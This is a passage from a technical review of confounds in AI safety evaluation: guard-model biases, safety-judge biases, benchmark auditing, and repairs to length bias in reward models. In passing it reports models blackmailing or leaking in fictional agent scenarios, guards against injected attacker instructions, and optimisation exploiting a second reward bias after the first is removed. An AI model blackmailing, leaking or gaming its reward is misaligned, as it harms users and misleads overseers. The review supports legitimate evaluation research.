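The two edits may not be neutral either. The new tag labels the enclosed text as untrusted, which could help a guard distinguish the attacker's instructions from the agent's own action. Blocking fewer safe steps would then be an improvement rather than a sign that the guard relies on a confound. Renaming the tools removes information, since a name that begins with "delete" or "send" indicates what the tool does. Even with the description still there, a guard might reasonably block more calls to a tool whose name is a random code.

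The placebo edit can't settle this question, because it only measures how much the verdicts change when nothing relevant does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't have blinded raters check that the edits preserved the meaning. A fairer test would use a tag with an equally uninformative name and replace the tools' names with ordinary synonyms.

### Keyword bias in guard models

A guard can also learn a confound from its own training data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied guards that classify users' prompts. In the training data of one of them, WildGuard, harmless prompts are typically questions and harmful ones are typically commands. To find the words that go with each label, they computed

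LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

where w is a word and y a label. The logarithm measures how much the word raises the probability of the label, and p(w, y) is how often the two occur together. A common word with a moderate skew can therefore rank above a rare word with a strong one.

They then made up prompts by drawing words at random from the 100 words most associated with the harmful label, such as "controversial target from against". These lists contain no request, so a guard should let them through. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected them more often as they got longer, and more often than lists of words drawn at random from the guard's vocabulary. Like the one-word inputs in *Competency Problems*, these lists don't show how many real prompts a guard gets wrong.

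Results on ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret. Of the prompts WildGuard flagged, 98.4% were actually harmful in XSTest, but only 39.9% were in OR-Bench. The harmless prompts in XSTest use much the same words as those in WildGuard's training data, while those in OR-Bench contain more words associated with harm. Keyword bias would explain the difference in accuracy, but so would OR-Bench having a smaller share of harmful prompts or harmless prompts that are more difficult to judge.

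Tasawong and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias without retraining the guard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords. They then subtracted part of the guard's output for the shuffled prompt from its output for the original. At full strength, the correction for words associated with harm raised precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, from 69.2% to 75.0%. It also lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, from 93.6% to 86.3%, evidently because those words carry some real information about harm.

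### Biases of safety judges

Many safety evaluations use an AI judge to decide whether each answer is safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families. In a tie test like Soumik's, each judge compared an answer with a copy that differed only in a surface feature. When the copy added an apology, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated it as safer, with a net preference of 97 percentage points. Command R had a net preference of 49 points against the apology, and Command R Plus was close to neutral.

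The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, in which the judge compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points, while changing the order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points. Greater length had almost no effect. A tie test can therefore reveal a bias but greatly exaggerate its influence on a real comparison.

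Checking a judge against human labels may not expose this kind of bias. If most of the safe answers in the human-labelled data contain an apology, a judge can match the labels just by favouring answers that apologise. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more robust. Combining several judges improved both agreement and robustness but didn't remove the biases.

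*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of tone changes on eight judges' verdicts with how much those verdicts varied when repeated. It found that most of the judges were robust to changes of tone but a few weren't, and that instructions to grade only the content helped.

Even rewording a judge's instructions can change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave the same judge model several sets of instructions with the same meaning. The set describing the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently led to more "harmful" verdicts than two others. Without human labels, the study couldn't establish which set was more accurate.

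*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) found that LLM judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge's agreement with humans on violent content is therefore weak evidence that it can assess financial advice.

### When fluency affects the safety score

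Answers that make little sense pose a different problem for judges. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models (124 million to 4 billion parameters) on five safety and bias benchmarks, producing 741,312 evaluations. In most of these, an answer could score 0 for harmful, 0.5 for ambiguous or 1 for safe. A score of 0.5 often goes to an answer that neither complies with a harmful request nor refuses it, including irrelevant text and gibberish.

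Averaging these scores mixes safety with the ability to write a coherent answer. Suppose 5% of an incoherent model's answers are harmful, 90% are ambiguous and 5% are safe, while 40% of a fluent model's answers are harmful, 10% are ambiguous and 50% are safe. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.55, so they seem about equally safe. Counting ambiguous answers as safe changes the scores to 0.95 and 0.60, and counting them as harmful changes them to 0.05 and 0.50. The ranking therefore depends on how ambiguous answers are scored, even though neither model's behavior changes.

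Shaik and colleagues found such reversals in practice. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o as judge labelled 55% of the answers from 16 of the models ambiguous. A model's rank varied by 7.4 places on average depending on how those answers were counted. On Simple Safety Tests, which has shorter and plainer prompts, only 6% were ambiguous and ranks varied by less than one place on average.

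Ambiguous verdicts were more common for prompts that drew long, unpredictable answers, and less common when the answers were coherent and close to the prompt's subject. A classifier trained on features of the prompts, answers and models could predict which verdicts would be ambiguous, even for six models left out of training, with an AUC of 0.905 on HarmBench. The verdicts therefore partly reflect how well a model writes. "Ambiguous" can be a sensible label for gibberish, but treating such an answer as half safe distorts the results. The distortion probably matters less for larger models, which received far fewer ambiguous verdicts on AirBench, another of the five benchmarks.

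Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of answers that aren't ambiguous. This penalises incoherent models, but it gives zero both to a model that writes only gibberish and to one that complies with every harmful request. They also recommend reporting the harmful, ambiguous and safe shares separately, which avoids this problem.

A multiple-choice test doesn't need a judge, but it can have a similar problem. BBQ, which tests for social bias, expects the letter of an answer. One small DeepSeek model often began with a word such as "Okay" instead, so its near-zero score reflected a failure to follow the format rather than social bias.

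### Automated checks for broken tasks

Scores can also be wrong because parts of a benchmark contradict each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which is built to find such errors in tests where a program checks an agent's result. A language model reads each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software setup together, and reports any inconsistencies for an expert to review.

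ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that passed several rounds of expert review. BenchGuard still found 12 defects in it that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One task required a list of molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the scoring script checked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

Tu and colleagues also ran it on 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently identified 24 problems. Five language models together found 20 of the 24, compared with 13 for the best single model. The whole run cost less than $15, but it produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates or matters of judgment, so people still had to sort them.

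BenchGuard checks whether a task works as described, not whether a benchmark has confounds. It could report no problems in a benchmark where every unsafe action used the same tool, because no individual task would contain a contradiction. Tu and colleagues tested it mainly on scientific benchmarks, and not on safety evaluations. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate tool, developed at the same time, in which an auditing agent can also run code and inspect files. The audit covered 168 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks.

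### What the total score tracks

Even with sound items and scoring, a safety score may rise only because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. The title refers to the resulting risk that developers present capability gains as progress on safety.

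Wang and colleagues examined this question for agents. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge, and compared the rankings of models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For R-Judge, the answer depended on how they summarised the same verdicts:

| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
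| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Share of safe records cleared | +0.16 | +0.07 |

A model could get a perfect score on the last measure by calling everything safe, even though it may look like the purest measure of safety. A correlation with capability is also not always a flaw. Recognising a dangerous action requires understanding what it does, so more capable models should do better at it. The correlation is a problem mainly when someone presents the score as evidence of safety separate from capability.

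Capability can also lower a safety score. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models, at 0.89. The score doesn't show how much of that result came from refusals and how much from failed attempts. An evaluation can separate the two by reporting refusals and giving the same models harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

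Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour on other tests. Models with higher capability scores did better on ordinary tasks (+0.60) but were somewhat less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models, so it may not be a general pattern. AgentHarm scores still correlated at +0.72 with resistance to a separate set of harmful requests after the researchers adjusted for capability. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this suggests that AgentHarm measures that behaviour, but not that it measures safety in general.

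Their results also show that a small sample can easily mislead. Among the first seven models, those that cleared more safe records in R-Judge seemed to have worse AgentHarm scores, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Different agent-safety benchmarks can rank the same models very differently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four of them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, which gives no evidence of a shared ranking. All four benchmarks could still be valid, because resisting injected instructions and refusing harmful tasks are different abilities, but a developer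 can't use one score in place of another.

Weak agreement is more worrying when benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A good benchmark should agree with others for the same concept and less with those for different concepts. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly, perhaps because their creators define the concept differently. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

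To test whether a particular benchmark has the wrong label, Desai and colleagues computed

average |ρ| with benchmarks for the suspected concept − average |ρ| with others for the stated concept

where ρ is Spearman's correlation. A positive value means that the benchmark behaves more like a test of the suspected concept. For accuracy on BBQ, the value was positive for reasoning. A model can thus move up the BBQ ranking by reasoning better, without becoming less biased. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

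## Removing a confound and checking the result

Once an audit shows that a reward model relies on a confound, the model's developer can change the preference pairs, reweight them in training, or edit the trained model. Any of these repairs can overcorrect and make the model penalise a feature it used to favour. A repaired model can also pass the audit that found the problem and still perform worse in use.

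### Rebalancing and matching pairs

The simplest repair is to discard pairs until the confound no longer predicts the labels. This requires a way to compute the confounding feature, but no new text or labels. If the longer response wins 6,200 of 10,000 pairs, randomly dropping 2,400 of those wins leaves 7,600 pairs in which the longer response wins half the time. A stronger confound requires discarding much more data, and at a 90% win rate only 2,000 pairs would be left.

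A developer can instead keep only pairs whose two responses have about the same length. Training on these matched pairs can't give the reward model a preference for length, but it also can't correct one inherited from the underlying language model.

Balancing can also create a bias. Suppose one response in each of 10,000 pairs is more complete, and it is the longer one in 8,000 of them. Readers care only about completeness, and the more complete response wins 70% of the time whatever its length. The longer response then wins 5,600 + 600 = 6,200 pairs, so a simple check flags length. Dropping 2,400 of these pairs at random has this effect:

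| More complete response is | Its win rate before | Its win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 70% | 59% |
| Shorter | 70% | 79% |

Completeness now counts for more in a short response than in a long one. The logistic model that separated the effect of lists from that of length gives the longer of two equally complete responses only a 38% chance of winning, although the readers were indifferent to length. Balancing length only among pairs of about equal quality avoids this problem, but it requires a separate measure of quality.

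Something similar has probably happened in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes the newer reward models' penalty on verbose maths solutions to their developers' efforts to remove length bias from the training data. It also finds that two earlier studies' length-balancing results are consistent with overcorrection.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

A developer can also add pairs in which the confound doesn't predict which response is better. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM* without writing new text, by combining each prompt's two responses with responses to two other, randomly chosen prompts. A response written for the prompt is always labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. Each original pair yields 14 new examples, in which a long or heavily formatted response often loses because it answers a different prompt.

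Many of these examples are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding them increased the training data from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, and the enlarged dataset was much more balanced.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 64 responses per prompt, the average length of the selected responses fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

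This method doesn't require anyone to name the confound. Its weakness is that it keeps the original, skewed pairs in the data. A model could learn to reject off-topic responses and still prefer the longer of two relevant ones. The shorter selected responses suggest that this was not the main outcome. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they planted a confound. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses, and their reward model learned a weaker preference for the phrase than an ordinary one did.

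In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants. Some had the same content at a different length, and others had different content at about the same length.

Kim and colleagues used the first kind to diagnose the bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. If it prefers B once A has been shortened to B's length, its preference for A probably depended on length. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of the variants reversed the preference. For these pairs, they added training examples in which B beats the shortened A, and others in which a response beats a degraded version of itself of the same length. This produced about 412,000 examples.

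The reversed labels came from a reference reward model, not from people. The method assumes that a preference between two responses of equal length reflects their content, but it could also reflect tone or formatting.

Kim and colleagues then retrained an existing reward model on these examples. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and the retrained model scored between 49% and 53% on all four parts of RewardBench. The model no longer strongly preferred longer responses, but these scores are little evidence that it judged content instead. A version of the retraining that used less compute, adjusting only a small set of added weights, left accuracy on the first test at 24.8%.

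But a language model trained with the repaired reward did better than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its answers became 45% shorter. The unadjusted win rate rose less, from 28.5% to 32.6%. A developer who looked only at reward model accuracy would probably have rejected this repair, even though it improved both win rates.

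*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2026) presents Crome, a method that changes the qualities that should matter rather than the confound. For each prompt, a language model lists relevant qualities, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them, and the better version becomes the chosen response. Making an answer more accurate may lengthen it, while making it more concise shortens it, so length no longer consistently predicts which response is chosen.

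Crome averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same original pairs. On the harder RewardBench 2, it improved the overall score from 58.0% to 63.6% but did slightly worse than the ordinary model on mathematics and precise instructions.

Srivastava and colleagues tested length bias on 761 RewardBench questions whose correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. Crome scored 83.2% and the ordinary model 63.5%. A model that simply preferred short responses would also do well on this test, although it would be unlikely to match Crome's 87.8% overall. To rule out overcorrection, an auditor also needs to test questions whose correct response is the longer one.

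The effect on the length of a trained language model's answers was much smaller. They averaged 3,445 characters with Crome and 3,572 with the ordinary reward, a difference of 4%, although the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

The repair also depends on which qualities the language model lists as important. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced that list with surface features such as length, formatting and emoji, accuracy fell considerably. A list that wrongly included "thoroughness" for every prompt could strengthen a length bias.

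### Training on ties

An ordinary preference pair always has a winner, so, like the edited pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, it can't directly teach a model that a difference is irrelevant. A tie can. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, Crome's loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest when the scores are equal, at 0.69. It rises to 0.81 for a difference of one point and 1.13 for two, in either direction.

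It is hard to find pairs that really are ties. Crome, like RRM, attaches two answers to an unrelated question, so neither is useful. This needs no human labels and covers confounds that nobody has identified. But a model could learn to ignore formatting in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Paraphrases of the same answer would test the relevant case more directly, but they gave a smaller improvement on RewardBench.

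The evidence for ties is mixed. In Crome, adding any of four kinds of tie improved accuracy over the rewritten pairs alone. In RRM, ties raised a trained model's length-adjusted win rate only from 51.7% to 52.5%, and lowered its score on a second test, MT-Bench, from 8.44 to 8.31. Ties overcorrect when the feature has some value. For example, if a numbered list makes a procedure easier to follow, labelling the versions with and without it as a tie teaches the model to ignore that improvement.

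### Reweighting pairs

Reweighting keeps every pair but counts some more than others. If the longer response wins 62% of the time, giving those pairs a weight of 0.5/0.62 = 0.81 and the others 0.5/0.38 = 1.32 makes the two groups count equally. The effective number of pairs is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 10,000 pairs, this is about 9,420, compared with the 7,600 that remain after discarding. At a 90% win rate, it is 3,600, compared with 2,000 after discarding.

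These figures assume accurate labels. When the longer response wins 90% of the time, each pair that the shorter response won counts nine times as much as one it lost, which also magnifies any labelling errors among those pairs. Balancing several features at once can produce more extreme weights, and reweighting cannot supply combinations of features that are missing from the data. Reweighting also has the same effect on completeness as discarding pairs at random, so it overcorrects in the same circumstances. Swapping the labels, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals on LMArena, is more drastic and makes sense only when the original labels are wrong for the purpose.

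### Editing the trained reward model

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can edit its activations. Fein and colleagues first build a difference-of-means probe for the unwanted feature from the activations just before the model computes its score. For length, the examples are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction p. They then replace each activation h with

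h − α(p·h)p

where p·h measures how far h points along p, and α is the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the activation has no component left in that direction. To remove several features, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

In a reward model whose last step is linear, the score is w·h plus a constant, so the edit changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p), which subtracts a multiple of the probe's output. If the probe also responds to something useful, the edit removes that too.

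The edit narrowed the score gap between verbose and concise solutions in both the older model, which favoured verbosity, and the newer ones, which penalised it. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model and rose slightly for some of the newer ones, as expected when a length penalty disappears. After the edit for hedging, all five models preferred direct answers to questions they could answer and hedged answers to questions they couldn't.

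Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits, 69.3% after the edit for length and 70.1% after the edit for hedging. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits did not significantly reduce accuracy, but their test only ruled out a loss of five points or more. Five points is about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard.

They also tried edits of different strengths on stated confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and noted which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on questions it can answer itself. The table shows the correlation between the two:

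| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The full edit doubled the correlation for the first model but removed most of it for the other two, whose preferences had contained more real information about correctness. A developer therefore has to tune the edit's strength separately for each model. The examples used to build the probe also have to match the kind of prompt it will be used on. Fein and colleagues built a new length probe from open-ended prompts for their tests on those prompts, instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

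### How removing one bias can strengthen another

All these repairs change a reward, but the developer cares about the outputs of a language model trained on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how a repair can succeed on the first and fail on the second. Training usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as, called the reference model. The best solution is

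π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x. Training therefore favours responses with high rewards, but any feature that goes with those responses in the reference model's outputs changes as well.

A constructed example shows the consequence. Suppose length and expressed confidence follow standard normal distributions in the reference model's outputs, with a correlation of −0.4. A negative correlation is plausible because hedging takes extra words. The reward is 1.0 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and β is 1. With normal distributions and a linear reward, training shifts the averages by

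length: 1.0 + (−0.4 × 0.5) = +0.8

confidence: 0.5 + (−0.4 × 1.0) = +0.1

The reward for length makes answers longer, and since longer answers tend to be less confident, this cancels most of the direct reward for confidence. Removing the length term also removes this restraint:

| Reward | Coefficient on length | Coefficient on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
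| Original | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Length term removed | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The model trained on the repaired reward is considerably more confident than before, but an audit of that reward would miss the problem, because it would find no reliance on length and the same reliance on confidence as before. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this problem, in which optimisation exploits a second bias more heavily after the first is removed.

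### The possible outcomes of a repair

The paper classifies repairs by comparing the outputs of two trained models, one optimised with the original reward and one with the repaired reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the one the repair targeted changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
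|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so a repair that happened to make a model less overconfident would fall in the right-hand column. A developer should check the direction of each change as well as its category.

Whether a repair works can also depend on the data used to design it. For example, a length correction may work when estimated from human labels but overcorrect when estimated from an AI judge's labels. The paper treats this sensitivity as a separate kind of failure.

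### Why audit scores can't identify the outcome

Developers usually check a repair on a fixed set of responses, such as a reward model benchmark. The paper proves that no score computed from such audit data can reliably distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response.

The proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit. Responses have three features: length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, and the repair removes length. In the audit data the three features are independent. Only the reference model differs between the four situations, through the correlations in its outputs. Removing length changes the average confidence of the trained model by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and its average quality by −1/β times the correlation between length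 and quality. With β = 1, this gives:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, both rewards and the true quality of each response are the same in every row, so ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations must be the same too, even though the outcomes differ. A larger or more varied audit set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the reference model.

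This proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common, and it relies on audit data that differ from the reference model's own outputs. If the auditor samples responses from the reference model and knows β, they can estimate the trained model's behaviour by weighting each response by exp(R/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model rarely produces.

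Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Repairs often change the spread of the scores, so a repaired reward can have a stronger or weaker effect on training than the original, even if both rank every pair the same way.

The paper also proves that measuring quality and every relevant spurious feature in the outputs of both trained models is enough to identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, since these measurements define the outcome categories, but developers can use it to decide what to collect.

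### A length penalty that raised confidence

To test for substitution in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

R − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

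| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The penalty made the model more confident but less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects.

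The researchers interpret the result as harmful substitution, in which optimisation moved from length to confidence. Hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to penalise it, so a length penalty further discourages it. But the experiment doesn't establish that the rise in confidence explains the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the shorter answers may also have left out reasoning the model needed.

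Correlated features don't always lead to substitution. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Tests of published length corrections

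The researchers also retested a correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. It estimates how reward varies with length across many prompts and subtracts that trend. The researchers applied it to five reward models and used best-of-N selection. On a set of open-ended prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which appears to be an excellent result.

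Like the overall correlations on RewardBench 2, that correlation pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the whole trend can therefore remove too much. After the subtraction, all four newer reward models had a negative correlation within prompts, and for three of them it was stronger than the original one. Length-adjusted win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On school mathematics, the within-prompt correlations ended up positive, and one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

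The activation edit did better. In the best-of-N test by Fein and colleagues, with 64 responses per prompt, it reduced the average absolute correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on open-ended questions. Average accuracy on school mathematics rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The length-adjusted win rate rose for four of the five reward models but fell for the fifth, so even this correction needs a separate check for each reward model.

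*Reward Bias Substitution* then surveys 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five of them, including the two corrections the researchers had retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured the outputs of a trained or selected model and found an improvement, but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in output quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting outputs were, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect. For most of these corrections, the published evidence can't establish whether they succeeded.

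### Checking a repair

The paper recommends that developers optimise against both the original and the repaired reward and compare the outputs. A short run of reinforcement learning will do, and so will best-of-N selection, which is cheaper because one set of sampled responses can serve for both rewards. The check has four main requirements:

- Use at least two reference models from different families, since the same repair can succeed with one and fail with another.
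- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs, whichever feature the repair targeted.
- Report correctness, preferably on questions that the model has to answer in its own words.
- Report the usual audit score and the spread of the rewards before and after the repair.

If quality falls, the developer should repeat the test with weaker versions of the repair, for example by subtracting a quarter, half and three quarters of the length term. If one of these improves on the original reward, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality. To check whether the repair depends on its source data, the developer can estimate it twice, once from human labels and once from an AI judge's.

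Small changes may be due to chance, so the paper suggests counting only changes larger than their margin of error. It doesn't correct for testing several features, accepting some false alarms to avoid missing a real substitution.

The check covers only the features on the list, so a repair that shifts optimisation towards flattery or false citations will pass if nobody measures them. Averages can also hide changes, for example if a model becomes overconfident on hard questions and more cautious on easy ones. Features such as length, which partly reflect quality, don't fit neatly into a scheme that labels each feature either spurious or relevant. The check also requires a trustworthy measure of quality. A program can verify answers to trivia and mathematics questions, but for advice or creative writing the developer has to rely on human raters or an AI judge, whose preferences may contain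 the confound the repair was meant to remove.

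## What routine auditing costs and whether to require it

Developers can compare the responses in each pair before labeling, test the labels once raters have supplied them, and test a reward model's reliance on a feature only after training. Studies recommend most of these confound checks separately, and the schedule below combines them. Its order and its triggers for closer inspection are suggestions, and no study has tested the schedule as a whole.

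| When | What to run | What prompts closer inspection | Where the check comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before labelling | Define the construct and describe how the responses differ | Many pairs differ in something raters shouldn't reward | Movva and colleagues, whose features need no labels |
| Before training | Win rates, a feature-only baseline and a group holdout | A crude rule beats chance by several points on a source left out | Demirkiran and Ernstberger, for safety data |
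| After training or repair | Paired edits with a placebo, then a comparison of outputs | An effect exceeds the placebo's, or people don't share the preference | Demirkiran and Ernstberger for the edits, *Reward Bias Substitution* for the outputs |
| Before publishing an evaluation | Constant answers, crude rules and a domain holdout | A crude rule scores nearly as well as the models | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |

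Demirkiran and Ernstberger call a strong result from a crude rule "a trigger, not a verdict". Such a result should lead somebody to read examples and run a stricter test, not to delete data automatically. The dataset's builders are best placed to judge whether a feature belongs to the construct, but they also have a deadline, so it makes sense for somebody outside the team to decide whether training or release goes ahead, and to give written reasons for overruling a warning.

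The record of an audit should contain:

- the definition of the construct and the date when somebody wrote it
- exact versions of the data, models, prompts and edits
- every feature tested, including those that had no effect
- effect sizes, margins of error and the groups left out of training
- what people checked by hand and how often they disagreed
- what nobody tested
- the decision, the reasons and the name of whoever made it

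This list is also a synthesis, but two studies show why exact versions and dates matter. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a fixed revision of each dataset and published digital fingerprints of their prompts and selected steps. They note that they chose those steps after seeing the labels and earlier guard decisions, so the selection wasn't preregistered.

In the second study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave and registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later found that they had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. With the correct rate, their method went from slightly better than assuming no change to slightly worse, although neither difference was statistically significant. They published both versions,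 so readers can see how much the error affected the comparison.

### Computing costs and human review

The paired tests of guards cost very little. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report these bills:

| Guard | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 960 calls | 3.25 million | 32,000 | $3.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 960 calls | 2.70 million | 173,000 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.5, without repeated calls | 0.72 million | 49,000 | $5.07 |

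The local work ran on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. The checks on labels and stored predictions needed no paid model, and running TS-Guard on 256 inputs took about 44 minutes.

The bills are small partly because the test used only 64 steps. Haiku's estimated response to the reworded tag had a 95% range more than 12 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many steps and cost about $14. Running the same number of calls per step on all 1,220 steps in the dataset would cost about $65.

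Published costs for feature discovery are scarce, but the number of calls allows a rough estimate. WIMHF, the method of Movva and colleagues, produces five candidate descriptions for each of 32 features and checks each description on 300 pairs, for a total of 48,000 judgments. At the average price per call that Demirkiran and Ernstberger paid for Luna and Haiku, these would cost between $24 and $170 per dataset. The cost would be higher for longer responses and lower if each call checked several descriptions. By comparison, BenchGuard's run on 50 biology tasks cost less than $15.

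Human review costs much more. The estimates below assume two minutes per judgment, five minutes per BenchGuard report and $50 an hour. The numbers of judgments follow the studies' designs, except for the 20 pairs per feature and the two reviewers per edit, which are assumptions.

| Review | Judgments | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 20 pairs for each of 20 features from WIMHF | 400 | 13 | $670 |
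| Have two people check both single edits of 64 agent steps | 256 | 9 | $430 |
| Have three people compare 100 edited pairs for each of five features | 1,500 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Sort BenchGuard's 383 reports | 383 | 32 | $1,600 |

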